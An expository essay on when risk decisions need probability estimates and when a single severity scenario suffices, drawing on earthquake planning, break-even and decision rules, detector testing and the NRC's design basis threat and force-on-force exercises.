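# Which risk decisions need probability estimates and which a severity scenario can settle

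## Severity, likelihood and the questions asked of a risk analysis

Risk analysis studies which harmful events could happen, how likely they are and how much damage they would do. Governments, engineers and insurers use it to make decisions about earthquakes, industrial accidents, terrorist attacks and, more recently, AI systems. Some of these decisions depend on how likely the event is, so making them well requires at least a rough judgement of that likelihood. Others can be made by describing one severe event in detail and working out what would happen.

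Some of an earthquake planner's decisions need probability estimates, but a severity scenario can settle whether a city's ambulances would cope with a particular large earthquake. Ceferino, Mitrani-Reiser and colleagues (2020), in *Effective plans for hospital system response to earthquake emergencies*, studied nearly that question for Lima, Peru. They modelled a magnitude 8.0 earthquake, similar to the one that struck near the city in 1940, and assumed that it came at night, when most people are at home. They estimated that about 4,700 people would need surgery and that, on average, only 87 of the 182 operating rooms in the study would still work. If hospitals used only their own ambulances, and moved patients to the nearest working hospital only after losing every operating room, the average wait for surgery would be 29 days. If they shared ambulances across the city and sent patients wherever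 there was room, the wait would fall to 11 days. Neither figure depends on whether such an earthquake strikes Lima once a century or once in a thousand years.

The same planner may also have to say how strong new buildings should be, and even a detailed scenario of one earthquake cannot settle that. Extra strength costs money upfront, and how much is worth buying depends on how often shaking of each intensity is likely to occur during a building's life. Small nearby earthquakes, large distant ones and a rare rupture of the closest fault all contribute to that shaking, so the planner needs probability estimates for many possible earthquakes.

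### Three questions and four terms

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An analyst who answers them ends up with a list, each row of which holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The whole list is the risk:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

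In a footnote they remove the probabilities and call the remaining pairs of scenario and damage a hazard. The Lima study describes one such pair in great detail.

A *severity scenario* is a harmful event described in enough detail to work out its consequences, with no statement of how likely it is. *Event likelihood* is the probability that the harmful event, or the attempt to cause it, happens in a given period. *Conditional performance* is the probability that a safeguard or response works, given that the scenario is under way. *Expected loss* is the loss from an event multiplied by its likelihood, summed over the events considered.

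Event likelihood and conditional performance are both probabilities and are easy to confuse. Ceferino and colleagues simulated their earthquake 1,000 times because, even when the earthquake is given, nobody knows exactly which buildings will fall or which operating rooms will survive. Under the plan with the 29-day average wait, one simulation in ten gave a wait of more than 64 days. A severity scenario can therefore include many probabilities, but it leaves out the chance that the event happens.

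In an invented example, a town faces a moderate earthquake with a likelihood of 1 in 50 a year, which would cost it $10 million, and a severe one with a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 a year, which would cost $200 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $10 million plus 0.001 × $200 million, or $400,000 a year. If the severe earthquake strikes, the ambulance service has a 70 percent chance of reaching all the badly injured within a day, which is its conditional performance. The chance that in any one year the severe earthquake strikes and the ambulance service fails to reach them all within a day is 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

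If geologists now revise the likelihood of the severe earthquake to 1 in 200 a year, the town's expected loss triples to $1.2 million a year, and a strengthening programme that seemed too expensive may now seem worth the money. The revision doesn't change the ambulance service's figure of 70 percent.

Before the revision, each earthquake contributed $200,000 a year to the expected loss, but the town could probably absorb a $10 million loss, while a $200 million loss might ruin it. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as "probability times consequence" for this reason. They prefer "probability and consequence", and would show a decision-maker a curve giving, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise considers expected loss useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for someone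 who gives more weight to the extremes. Drawing the curve still requires likelihoods, so neither objection is a reason to do without them.

### Which earthquake decisions call for which analysis

Earthquake engineers have long argued over when to use severity scenarios and when to use probability estimates. What they call a *deterministic* analysis studies a severity scenario. The analyst postulates one or more earthquakes "without explicit consideration of the probability" that they will occur, in the words of the National Academies' *Ground-Shaking Hazard*. A *probabilistic* analysis covers all the earthquakes that could affect a place and the likelihood of each.

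McGuire (2001), in *Deterministic vs. probabilistic earthquake hazards and risks*, sorted common decisions by whether deterministic or probabilistic analysis should predominate. His general rule is that the more quantitative the decision, the more it calls for probabilistic analysis.

| Decision | How quantitative | Predominant approach |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of new buildings | Highly | Probabilistic |
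| Strengthening of existing buildings (retrofit) | Highly | Probabilistic |
| Insurance and reinsurance | Highly | Probabilistic |
| Redundant industrial systems | Varies | Both |
| Emergency response (plans and training) | Mostly not | Deterministic |
| Recovery after an earthquake | Mostly not | Deterministic |
| Long-term recovery of one locality | Mostly not | Deterministic |
| Long-term recovery of a whole region | Mostly | Probabilistic |

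He argues that an informed decision about design, retrofit or insurance usually has to account for every possible event and its probability. For example, insurers often base decisions on the loss they expect once in 250 or 500 years, which they cannot calculate without assigning likelihoods. Scenarios still serve as a check. An engineer can ask what the largest earthquake at the closest distance would do to a design, and an insurer can work out a "maximum foreseeable loss".

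His reason for the emergency plans is practical. Planning for a disaster takes so much effort that planners cannot do it for many events at once, so they must choose one and use it to check communications, mobility, response times, and medical and staffing needs. The Lima study suggests a further reason, which would hold even if planners had unlimited time. The likelihood of the earthquake made no difference to whether there were enough ambulances.

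Redundant industrial systems, which have backups for their essential parts, may call for either a probabilistic analysis or a single scenario, depending on what threatens them. Where the main danger is shaking that many faults could cause, McGuire recommends a probabilistic analysis, perhaps of the shaking at several locations at once. Where a lifeline such as a pipeline crosses an active fault, the analysis needs to show what happens to the system when that fault moves, and one scenario is enough for that.

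The classification of regional recovery is the least settled. McGuire classes it as mostly quantitative, and hence probabilistic, but he also writes that plans for immediate or long-term recovery usually involve deterministic exercises, and that regional assessments often benefit most from deterministic models. The type of decision is evidently only a rough guide to the kind of analysis it needs. A regional authority needs likelihoods to decide how much to put in a reserve fund, but not to work out whether it could rehouse everyone after a given earthquake.

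### The case against designing for the worst earthquake

McGuire considers it a poor use of money to make every building withstand the worst possible earthquake in regions in the middle of a tectonic plate, where great earthquakes are rare. If 1,000 cities there each faced a worst-case earthquake about once in 10,000 years, each would have a 50/10,000, or 0.005, chance of experiencing it over 50 years, a typical design lifetime. About five of the cities would experience it. Designers, however, make their decisions building by building, and for any one building the extra strength would have only a 0.005 chance of ever being useful. A more typical choice is to design for the shaking that recurs about once in 475 years, which a building has roughly a 0.1 chance of experiencing in its lifetime.

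A national disaster agency has to consider all 1,000 cities together. If their earthquakes are independent, the chance that at least one city is hit within 50 years is over 99 percent. The agency therefore has good reason to prepare for such an earthquake, even though no individual architect should design for one.

McGuire gives no costs, and without them the 0.005 does not prove his conclusion. A probability of 0.005 in 50 years may be far too high for a structure whose collapse would be a catastrophe. *Deterministic versus probabilistic seismic hazard analysis for critical structures* takes a contrary view for such cases. It argues that the records are fragmentary, that earthquakes do not recur evenly, and that averaging the opinions of experts who use different criteria is meaningless. It holds that the deterministic method avoids a "falsely precise time element" by using geological tests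 of whether a fault matters, such as one movement in the past 12,000 years or several in 500,000. Those tests are themselves a coarse judgement of likelihood, because they exclude faults that move too seldom.

### A continuum between the two

McGuire describes a continuum between probabilistic and scenario analysis, along which analysts do both and give one more weight. They can use a probabilistic analysis to check whether a chosen scenario is realistic, and a list of scenarios to check whether the probabilistic analysis has missed anything important. He recommends going back and forth between the two by finding the earthquakes that dominate the hazard, modeling those in more detail, and then recalculating.

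His worked example is a site in Oakland, California. A preliminary analysis of all the nearby faults showed that the Hayward Fault dominated, so he refined the model of that fault alone to account for the direction in which it ruptures. He then compared the result with a worst-case earthquake of magnitude 7.1 on the fault. The 475-year shaking was close to the level that this earthquake would stay below with 84 percent confidence. Because large earthquakes are frequent in Oakland, a bridge designed for the 475-year shaking there is also designed to survive the worst case with high confidence. In the mid-plate cities, the two methods give very different answers.

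Planners also consider likelihood when they choose their scenarios. The California Geological Survey says that it does not always base its planning scenarios on the worst earthquake that could happen. It chooses earthquakes whose size and likelihood both justify preparing for them. Once planners have chosen a scenario, they can prepare for it without considering its likelihood.

US building codes show what can go wrong when a scenario is used to answer a question about likelihood. *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion* (Luco, Liu and Rukstales, 2017) explains that the codes aim at a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years, but near very active faults they substitute the shaking from a characteristic earthquake on the known fault wherever that is lower. Code writers justified this cap in 1997 partly as a way to avoid drastic changes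 in coastal California, and did not state its effect on risk. Luco and his co-authors calculated that in the capped areas, home to 11 to 12 million people, the chance of collapse is typically 2 to 3 percent and in places as high as 9.5 percent. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) sets out two ways to phase out the cap, and the national recommended provisions of 2020 adopted neither.

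### When nobody knows the likelihood

Earthquakes are a favourable case for estimating probability because they have long records and a physical theory, but the estimates can still be badly wrong. Stein and Friedrich (2014) point out that the Japanese government's map showed low hazard off Tohoku, where the great earthquake of 2011 struck. A 2001 map also gave a low hazard rating to the fault that caused the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed more than 100,000 people.

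Analysts can't measure a rate for attacks as they can measure the slip rate of a geological fault. The likelihood of an attack depends, as Paté-Cornell notes, on the adversary's strategies, means and preferences, and an adversary can change plans once a defence is in place. New technology is a separate problem because it has little or no record. Analysts of the first nuclear power plants drew on experience with the US Navy's submarine reactors, but not every new technology has such a close precedent. It is also harder to list what could go wrong with a new technology. Kaplan and Garrick recommend adding a row to the table of scenarios for those nobody has thought of, and estimating its likelihood from the fact that none of them has happened yet. That fact is some evidence after decades of operation but very little after two years. The misuse of AI systems involves both an adversary and a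 technology with a short history.

An analyst can still state a likelihood without data. For Kaplan and Garrick a probability measures a state of knowledge, and it is the only tool available when data are lacking. But an honest estimate of the chance of an unprecedented attack may span a very wide range, and that uncertainty carries over to any decision that depends on the estimate. So before anyone tries to narrow the range, it helps to find out whether the decision depends on the likelihood and, if so, how precisely the likelihood must be known. Sometimes the planner need only know whether it is above or below the break-even probability, at which a precaution's expected benefit equals its cost.

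## Testing whether a probability could change the decision

To find out whether a decision depends on an event's probability, a planner lists the options, including doing nothing, and works out the loss under each one if the event happens and if it does not. The planner uses these losses to calculate the probability at which the preferred option changes, then checks whether it falls inside the *uncertainty set*, the range of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. If it falls outside, the same option is preferred across the whole range, and a rough range is good enough. Otherwise, the planner has to narrow the range or choose by another rule.

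### The break-even formula

Suppose a precaution costs *C* a year, the event would cause a loss *L*, and the precaution would avert a share *r* of that loss. In a year without the event, the precaution costs *C* and doing nothing costs nothing. In a year with the event, doing nothing costs *L*, while a planner who bought the precaution loses *C* plus the remaining (1 − *r*)*L*. If the event likelihood is *p*, the expected loss is *pL* without the precaution and *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with it. The two are equal when

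pL = C + p(1 − r)L

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves *prL* = *C*, so the *break-even probability* is

p* = C / (rL)

Above *p*\* the precaution repays its cost on average, and below it the money is better spent elsewhere.

A precaution that costs $40 million a year and would avert half of a $10 billion loss breaks even if the annual probability of the loss is 0.8 percent ($40 million divided by $5 billion).

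| Event likelihood (a year) | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $45 million |
| 0.8% | $80 million | $80 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $140 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $290 million |
| 10% | $1,000 million | $540 million |

If the evidence puts the likelihood between 2 and 10 percent, the planner should buy the precaution, and experts who disagree about whether it is 3 or 9 percent do not need to resolve that first. If the range is 0.1 to 5 percent, a better estimate could change the decision, because buying would waste $35 million a year at the bottom of the range and save $210 million a year at the top.

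The values of *C*, *r* and *L* in the formula are often uncertain. If the precaution might avert only a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability could be as high as 4 percent. That falls within the 2 to 10 percent range, so the range no longer settles the choice. If the loss would bankrupt a government, the government may also count each dollar lost as two, which halves the break-even probability.

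Leaving out an option can matter as much. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $10 million a year and averts a fifth of the loss. It beats doing nothing once the likelihood passes 0.5 percent. Upgrading to the full precaution costs another $30 million a year and averts another $3 billion, which is worthwhile only above 1 percent. At 0.8 percent, the planner had been indifferent between the full precaution and doing nothing, but the cheaper precaution is now the best choice.

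The range also rests on assumptions. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, states a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An analyst who assumes that the next 50 years will resemble the last 50 can report a narrow range, but the planner then has to believe the assumption. It makes sense to start with the widest range the evidence allows and add assumptions only if the break-even point lies inside it.

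### Four cases that need no estimate of likelihood

One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every case considered and better in at least one. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can assign probabilities within that range, but the benefits exceed the cost throughout it.

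Dominance fails if the planner has left out a case. A hospital comparing two backup generators at the same price may find the more powerful one better in every power cut it has considered, but overlook that this model has to stand in the basement, where a flood would ruin it. Dominance also fails if the choice affects the likelihood of the cases. If a warehouse's night guards could not stop a burglary once it had begun, the owner would seem better off saving their wages whether or not there is a burglary. But guards may keep burglars away, and the comparison leaves out that benefit. The owner should instead compare cases that the guards do not affect, such as whether a gang is looking for targets in the area.

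Sometimes a legislature or regulator has already set a binding requirement for how much protection is enough, and the decision maker only has to check whether it is met. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration licenses food additives that do not cause cancer. A person who eats more of the additive than 90 percent of consumers must take in no more than the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, divided by a safety factor that is typically 100. If that dose were 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit would be 5 milligrams per kilogram a day. An examiner then needs to know how much of the additive people eat, but does not have to estimate the probability that it harms them.

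Regulators already made a judgement about likelihood when they chose a safety factor of 100 as enough for a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. A factor of 1,000 would give more assurance, so a severity scenario can't settle a dispute over the factor itself. It also can't settle a decision when the requirement is a probability. For some additives that cause cancer, the agency limits a heavy consumer's added lifetime risk to one in a million, so an examiner has to estimate that risk to check compliance.

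Adler is sceptical of such cut-offs in general. He argues that they are hard to justify for perfectly rational officials, who would weigh every probability, however small. They might be defensible as a way to save real officials time, but he finds no good method for telling which ones are justified.

A probability estimate can't change the decision when the break-even point falls outside any plausible range, as in the 2 to 10 percent example above. The same reasoning can reject a precaution. A $40 million precaution that would avert half of a $60 million loss would lose money even if the event were certain to happen every year.

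This case fails when the range is too narrow, and people tend to estimate ranges too narrowly. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median answer was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Experts seem to make a similar mistake when they estimate a range. They start from a central figure and move too little in either direction, so the true value falls outside their range too often. Abrahamsson also warns against keeping only the values that all the experts' ranges share, because the best-informed expert may be the one with the widest range.

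A planner can guard against this by asking how much wider the range would have to be to change the choice. In the example, the lower end would have to fall from 2 percent to below 0.8 percent. That may be a small margin if the evidence for the lower end is a short record or one expert's opinion.

Once an event is under way, the probability that it would happen no longer matters to the decision. A pilot whose engine has failed doesn't need statistics on how often engines fail. Paté-Cornell gives pilots and surgeons as examples of people who can make informed decisions on the spot, from training and experience, without a quantitative analysis. They still need to judge how likely each option is to succeed, such as the chance of reaching each of two runways.

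Probability matters again if the alarm may be false. Suppose evacuating a coast costs $20 million and would avert $200 million of harm if a tsunami were really coming. Evacuation is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is correct exceeds the break-even point of 10 percent ($20 million divided by $200 million). The likelihood of a second event may matter too. A dispatcher who sends every ambulance to one collapsed building has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that another is unlikely to collapse in the next hour.

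### What an estimate is worth

When the break-even point lies inside the range, the planner may want to pay for a better estimate. The estimate's *value of information* is the expected loss from choosing now minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing the estimate. If no possible result would change the choice, the value is zero.

In the 0.1 to 5 percent example, suppose for simplicity that the true likelihood is at one end of the range and that the planner thinks both ends equally probable. The average is 2.55 percent, so a planner who must choose now buys the precaution and expects to lose $167.5 million a year. A perfect study would let the planner skip the precaution if the likelihood were 0.1 percent and buy it if the likelihood were 5 percent. The expected annual loss would then be the average of $10 million and $290 million, or $150 million. The study is therefore worth $17.5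 million for each year the planner uses its result.

If the probability range is 2 to 10 percent and the precaution's effectiveness is known, the same study has no value for this decision, because the planner will buy the precaution whatever the result. The study might still help with another decision, such as how much money to keep in reserve. If the planner is unsure whether the precaution would avert half of the loss or a tenth, testing the precaution could change the choice.

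Waiting for the study's result also increases the expected loss. In the 0.1 to 5 percent example, a year without the precaution adds $87.5 million, equal to five years of the study's benefit. The planner would usually do better to buy the precaution now, study the likelihood meanwhile and cancel it later if the likelihood turns out to be low. This doesn't work for precautions that can't be cancelled, such as a sea wall.

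Sunstein points out that US guidance to regulators, in effect until 2023, suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs. He adds that the same lack of data will probably prevent an agency from calculating those costs. The calculation above avoided this problem by assuming that the two ends were equally probable, which is itself a judgement of likelihood.

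### Paté-Cornell's six levels

The test shows whether an estimate could change the decision. Paté-Cornell's *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996) considers how detailed that estimate should be. She distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5, and discusses when the most thorough treatment is worth its considerable cost. The table draws on Abrahamsson's level-by-level account, which includes some of his own comments.

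| Level | What the analyst produces | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards or ways to fail | Zero-risk policies, and clear choices with low costs |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | Decisions for which the maximum loss is all one needs to know |
| 2 | The worst loss that one can reasonably expect | Designing against a severe but plausible case |
| 3 | A best estimate or central value | Cost-benefit comparisons |
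| 4 | One probability distribution of outcomes | Decisions that depend on the chance of exceeding a given loss |
| 5 | A family of distributions that separates randomness from lack of knowledge | Decisions that also depend on how far study could reduce the uncertainty |

Paté-Cornell accepts that "some decisions do not need full explicit quantitative treatment of uncertainties". But Abrahamsson thinks that few practical safety decisions are clear enough for level 0, and that level 1 is rarely useful because an analyst can always imagine something worse than the supposed worst case. Level 2 exists partly to avoid that problem. Fire engineers work at this level when they design a public building against a severe but credible fire.

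Level 2 works poorly when a limited budget forces the planner to choose between designs or between risks. One upper bound may be far more pessimistic than another, and the planner can't tell from the analysis by how much. Paté-Cornell objects that there is no theoretical reason why ranking risks by their plausible upper bounds should give the same order as ranking them by their averages.

Abrahamsson's study of an ammonia store shows how much results can differ between levels. He calculated the concentration of gas 300 metres downwind of a tank that emptied in ten minutes. For one class of weather, combining the extreme values of every uncertain quantity gave a maximum of about 45,000 milligrams per cubic metre. He then gave those quantities probability distributions and drew 10,000 random combinations, and 95 percent of the results fell below about 12,000. An official who used the maximum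 would plan for almost four times that concentration. Both calculations assume that the leak happens, so even a level 4 analysis can be an analysis of a severity scenario.

For level 5, Abrahamsson repeated the random draws 40 times with different assumptions about the accuracy of the gas models, producing 40 curves instead of one. The spread between the curves comes from ignorance that better models might reduce, while the spread along each curve comes from variation such as changes in the wind.

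### Does every choice imply a probability?

Bayesians, who like Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a state of knowledge, object to the idea of deciding without one. In their view, a planner who turns down the $40 million precaution has implicitly judged the likelihood to be below 0.8 percent, and would do better to state that judgement openly, where others can criticise it. Paté-Cornell's 2025 essay defends the Bayesian approach on grounds of consistency. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, should not prefer C to A, and a person whose preferences meet a short set of such conditions will choose the option with the highest expected utility.

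Abrahamsson describes the usual way to get a probability from an expert when there are no data. The expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a spinning wheel stops in a marked area. The interviewer adjusts the area until the expert has no preference, and the marked share of the wheel is then the expert's probability of the event.

A planner's choice usually implies only a range of probabilities. Buying the precaution implies that the planner puts the likelihood at 0.8 percent or more, and turning it down implies a likelihood below that. These limits hold only if the planner accepts the figures for cost and loss and cares about the average outcome. A person may also be able to name a figure without having any reason to rely on it. Sunstein quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who remarks that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that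 Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asks whether anyone would act on the answer.

Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probabilities can properly reflect the little that analysts know about rare catastrophes. They also point out that the analyst and the decision-maker are in practice different people. An analyst who writes down 1 percent may know that it is a guess, but the minister who reads it may not. Reporting a range of 0.1 to 5 percent conveys more of what the analyst knows.

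The Bayesian argument is stronger when the same planner makes several choices. Suppose the planner who refused the $40 million precaution then pays $20 million a year for another one that would avert a tenth of the same $10 billion loss. This purchase makes sense only if the likelihood is above 2 percent, and the refusal only if it is below 0.8 percent, so no single likelihood justifies both. The planner has paid half the price of the refused precaution for a fifth of its protection. Using a range of likelihoods does not justify this inconsistency. A planner can avoid it by checking, before each decision, whether at least one likelihood in the range would justify the whole set of choices.

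A range does not settle the decision when it contains the break-even point. One old answer, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, and the running example shows why. If every percentage between 0.1 and 5 is equally likely, the average is 2.55 percent and the planner should buy the $40 million precaution. But the same range can also be described as once in 20 years to once in 1,000 years. If every whole number of years in between is equally likely, the average likelihood is about 0.4 percent and the planner should not buy it.

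### Maximin and minimax regret

Two rules need no probability within the range. A planner who follows *maximin* picks the option whose worst result is least bad. A planner who follows *minimax regret* picks the option whose largest *regret* is smallest. An option's regret in a given case is how much worse it does than the best option for that case.

Both rules favour the $40 million precaution when the range is 0.1 to 5 percent. They give different results if the cost rises to $140 million a year.

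| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 5% | Worst expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $10 million | $500 million | $500 million | $110 million |
| Precaution | $145 million | $390 million | $390 million | $135 million |

Maximin favours the precaution because the worst-case cost is $390 million with it and $500 million without it. Minimax regret favours going without, because buying an unnecessary precaution would waste $135 million, while going without a necessary one would cost an extra $110 million.

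In a choice like this one, a planner who follows maximin always acts as if the likelihood were at the top of the range, and one who follows minimax regret acts as if it were at the midpoint. A Bayesian could fairly say that both are using a probability after all. Both rules also depend heavily on the ends of the range, which are usually the figures the analyst knows least about.

Maximin is more extreme when the planner has no probability range at all. The planner can then compare only two outcomes, the event and no event, and the event is always the worse one. Maximin would therefore favour the precaution at any cost below the $5 billion a year it might avert, however unlikely the event.

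The political philosopher John Rawls, whose work made maximin widely known, did not recommend it for general use. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls thought it most reasonable when the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst result of the other options hardly acceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds a precautionary principle on all three conditions, and illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second, and most people with no idea of the odds would probably agree. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, the first might be better.

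Gardiner adds that the worst case must be a credible threat. This condition rules out fantastic scenarios, but applying it requires a rough judgement of likelihood. Sunstein's own objections are that the cautious option could impose large burdens and risks, give up great benefits or create new dangers whose likelihood is just as uncertain. For example, banning a technology to prevent a disaster might also prevent a medical breakthrough.

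Manski prefers minimax regret because an option whose largest regret is small is close to the best choice whatever the truth turns out to be. He also shows that a planner who follows this rule will often divide a population between two treatments. Suppose the $140 million would protect 100 identical ports at the same price each, and the planner can protect any number of them. If the planner protects 45 ports, the largest regret is about $61 million, compared with $110 million for protecting none and $135 million for protecting all.

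A common objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would pick can reverse the choice between two others. In the choice between protecting every port or none, suppose a third option costs $250 million a year and averts nine-tenths of the loss. At a 5 percent probability, its expected loss is $300 million, the lowest available, so the largest regret of taking no precaution rises to $200 million. The largest regret of the $140 million precaution stays at $135 million. The planner rejects the new option, whose largest regret is $241 million, but now buys the $140 million precaution, which the planner had turned down under the same rule when there were only two options.

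Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an "α-precautionary principle", which gives weight to both the best case and the worst, with α as the weight on the worst. In the $140 million example, the planner would buy the precaution if α were above about 0.55. Farber thinks the principle supports strong precautions against climate change and weaker ones against the uncertain risks of nanotechnology. But the planner has to choose α on some other basis than the evidence about the event, which does not determine it.

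These rules help least when nobody can narrow the range of possible harms or benefits. Sunstein describes a technology whose costs and benefits might each be anything from nothing to $900 billion. Banning it would avoid the worst case, so maximin favours a ban. But minimax regret gives no reason to prefer either choice, because the largest possible regret is $900 billion whether we allow the technology and it proves disastrous or ban it and lose an equally large benefit.

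## Checking capacity and safeguards against a specified scenario

When a legislature or regulator has already set a requirement, a planner can use a *sufficiency test* to check whether it is met. The test compares capacity or safeguards with the demands of one severity scenario. The planner specifies the scenario, works out the load it would impose, measures capacity, checks whether capacity exceeds the load by a safety margin, and reports a pass or a shortfall.

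### Testing a town's ambulances

Suppose the council of the invented town facing a severe earthquake requires its ambulances to bring everyone badly injured to hospital within 24 hours. The planner first writes down a scenario in which the earthquake strikes at night, closes the main bridge and badly injures 300 people.

An ambulance carries one patient at a time, and a round trip takes an hour and a half with the bridge closed, so moving 300 patients creates a load of 450 ambulance-hours. The town owns 30 ambulances, but the planner should count only those that would still be running. If six would be under repair or trapped behind rubble, and the other 24 could each work for 20 of the 24 hours, the capacity is 480 ambulance-hours.

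The town has 480 ambulance-hours available, 7 percent more than the load of 450, and a round trip of 97 minutes instead of 90 would use up the difference. The planner therefore adds a 25 percent margin, which raises the load to 562.5 ambulance-hours. The town is 82.5 ambulance-hours short of that, so it needs five more ambulances.

In symbols, if *D*(*s*) is the load in scenario *s*, *K*(*s*) the capacity and *m* the margin, the town passes when

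K(s) ≥ m × D(s)

The comparison doesn't include the likelihood of the event. The town is five ambulances short whether geologists expect the earthquake every ten years or every 10,000 years. Likelihood could matter indirectly by changing the inputs. A town that has such an earthquake every ten years might have better-trained crews, or ambulances still awaiting repair from the last one. The planner would include those facts in the town's capacity and make the same comparison.

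### Event likelihood and conditional performance

A safety margin is a crude allowance for uncertainty about the load and the capacity. The council could instead set its requirement as a probability, such as a 95 percent chance of getting everyone to hospital in time if the earthquake strikes. The planner would then have to estimate that chance, perhaps by simulating the same earthquake many times, as in the Lima study. The ambulance service in the earlier example, with a 70 percent chance, would miss the requirement whether the earthquake came every ten years or every 10,000.

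The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) defines vulnerability as the probability that a protective system fails to contain a particular hazardous event when that event occurs. The council warns against calculating terrorism risk by simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences. The three are not independent, because attackers respond to defences.

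How well a safeguard would work in a specified scenario is often easier to estimate than how likely the scenario is. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) suggests that narrow questions about a country's own systems may be easier to answer than questions about the overall risk. One of its examples is the probability that a detector at a border crossing will detect a specific level of radiation in a car. Officials can estimate this by repeatedly driving a test source past the detector, but they have no similar test for how often smugglers will try to bring radioactive material across.

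### How much 59 clean trials prove

Suppose officials require the detector to notice the source at least 95 percent of the time, and it has succeeded in every trial so far. If its true reliability were exactly 95 percent, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 percent for 58 trials and 4.8 percent for 59. So 59 is the smallest number of trials for which a detector that is 95 percent reliable or less would have under a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time. Statisticians say that 59 successes in 59 trials demonstrate 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence.

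Stricter requirements need many more trials.

| Reliability to support, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The 95 percent confidence figure describes the testing method, not the probability that this particular detector is good enough. That probability also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

The test also rejects many good detectors. One that works 99 percent of the time has only a 55 percent chance of working in all 59 trials. Officials can allow one failure if they run 93 trials, which protects equally well against accepting a bad detector and raises the good detector's chance of passing to 76 percent.

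The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and run under conditions like those in the scenario. If officials drive the same car past the detector 59 times on one dry afternoon, they learn little about how well the detector works in heavy rain. If identical conditions always produce the same result, those 59 trials provide no more evidence than one.

The inference fails against an attacker who looks for the weak case. Suppose the detector misses only loads with an unusual arrangement of cargo, which make up one in 1,000 of the loads that officials draw at random. Their 59 trials have a 94 percent chance of including no such load. But a smuggler who discovers the arrangement will use it every time, and the detector will miss every load. Running 10,000 random trials would not solve the problem, because officials would see about ten failures and report a reliability of 99.9 percent,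 which is correct for random loads but does not apply to the smuggler's.

Officials can ask skilled people to look for ways past a detector. If they find none, they can report that "four specialists with two weeks and a plan of the detector found no way past it", for example, but they can't give a percentage. Their report is reassuring only if real smugglers are no more capable or persistent than the specialists. Developers of AI models face the same difficulty when they test safeguards against deliberate misuse.

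### An adversary specified in advance

This kind of test requires deciding who the attacker is. Since 1979, the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have included *design basis threats*, which are general descriptions of the attackers that nuclear plants and certain fuel facilities must be able to defeat.

The public text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, covers both sabotage that could release radiation and theft of nuclear material. It describes the saboteurs as well-trained people who are willing to kill or be killed, know which equipment to attack and have help from an insider. They may come as one group or several and may carry automatic weapons and explosives. The text also includes vehicle bombs on land or water, an internal threat and a cyber attack. It doesn't give the number of attackers or the likelihood of an attack.

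The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current version of the rule, explains that the regulator keeps more specific details, such as particular weapons, in restricted documents. It can revise those documents after reviewing intelligence, without amending the public rule, as long as the changes stay within the rule's scope.

The main test of the guards is a mock attack, called a *force-on-force* exercise. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors first walk round the site, study the guards' positions and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force carries out these scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives, while a separate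 shift of guards continues to protect the plant.

The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a complete *target set*, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause severe damage to the reactor core or expose spent fuel. In the sufficiency test, the attack is the load, the guard force is the capacity, and the requirement is that no complete target set is lost.

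In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises in 17 inspections at power plants and one at a fuel facility. It judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards save the target set as a whole, but the attackers simulate the loss of part of it before the guards stop them. Eight exercises were ineffective between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year. The NRC classed all eight as findings of very low security significance.

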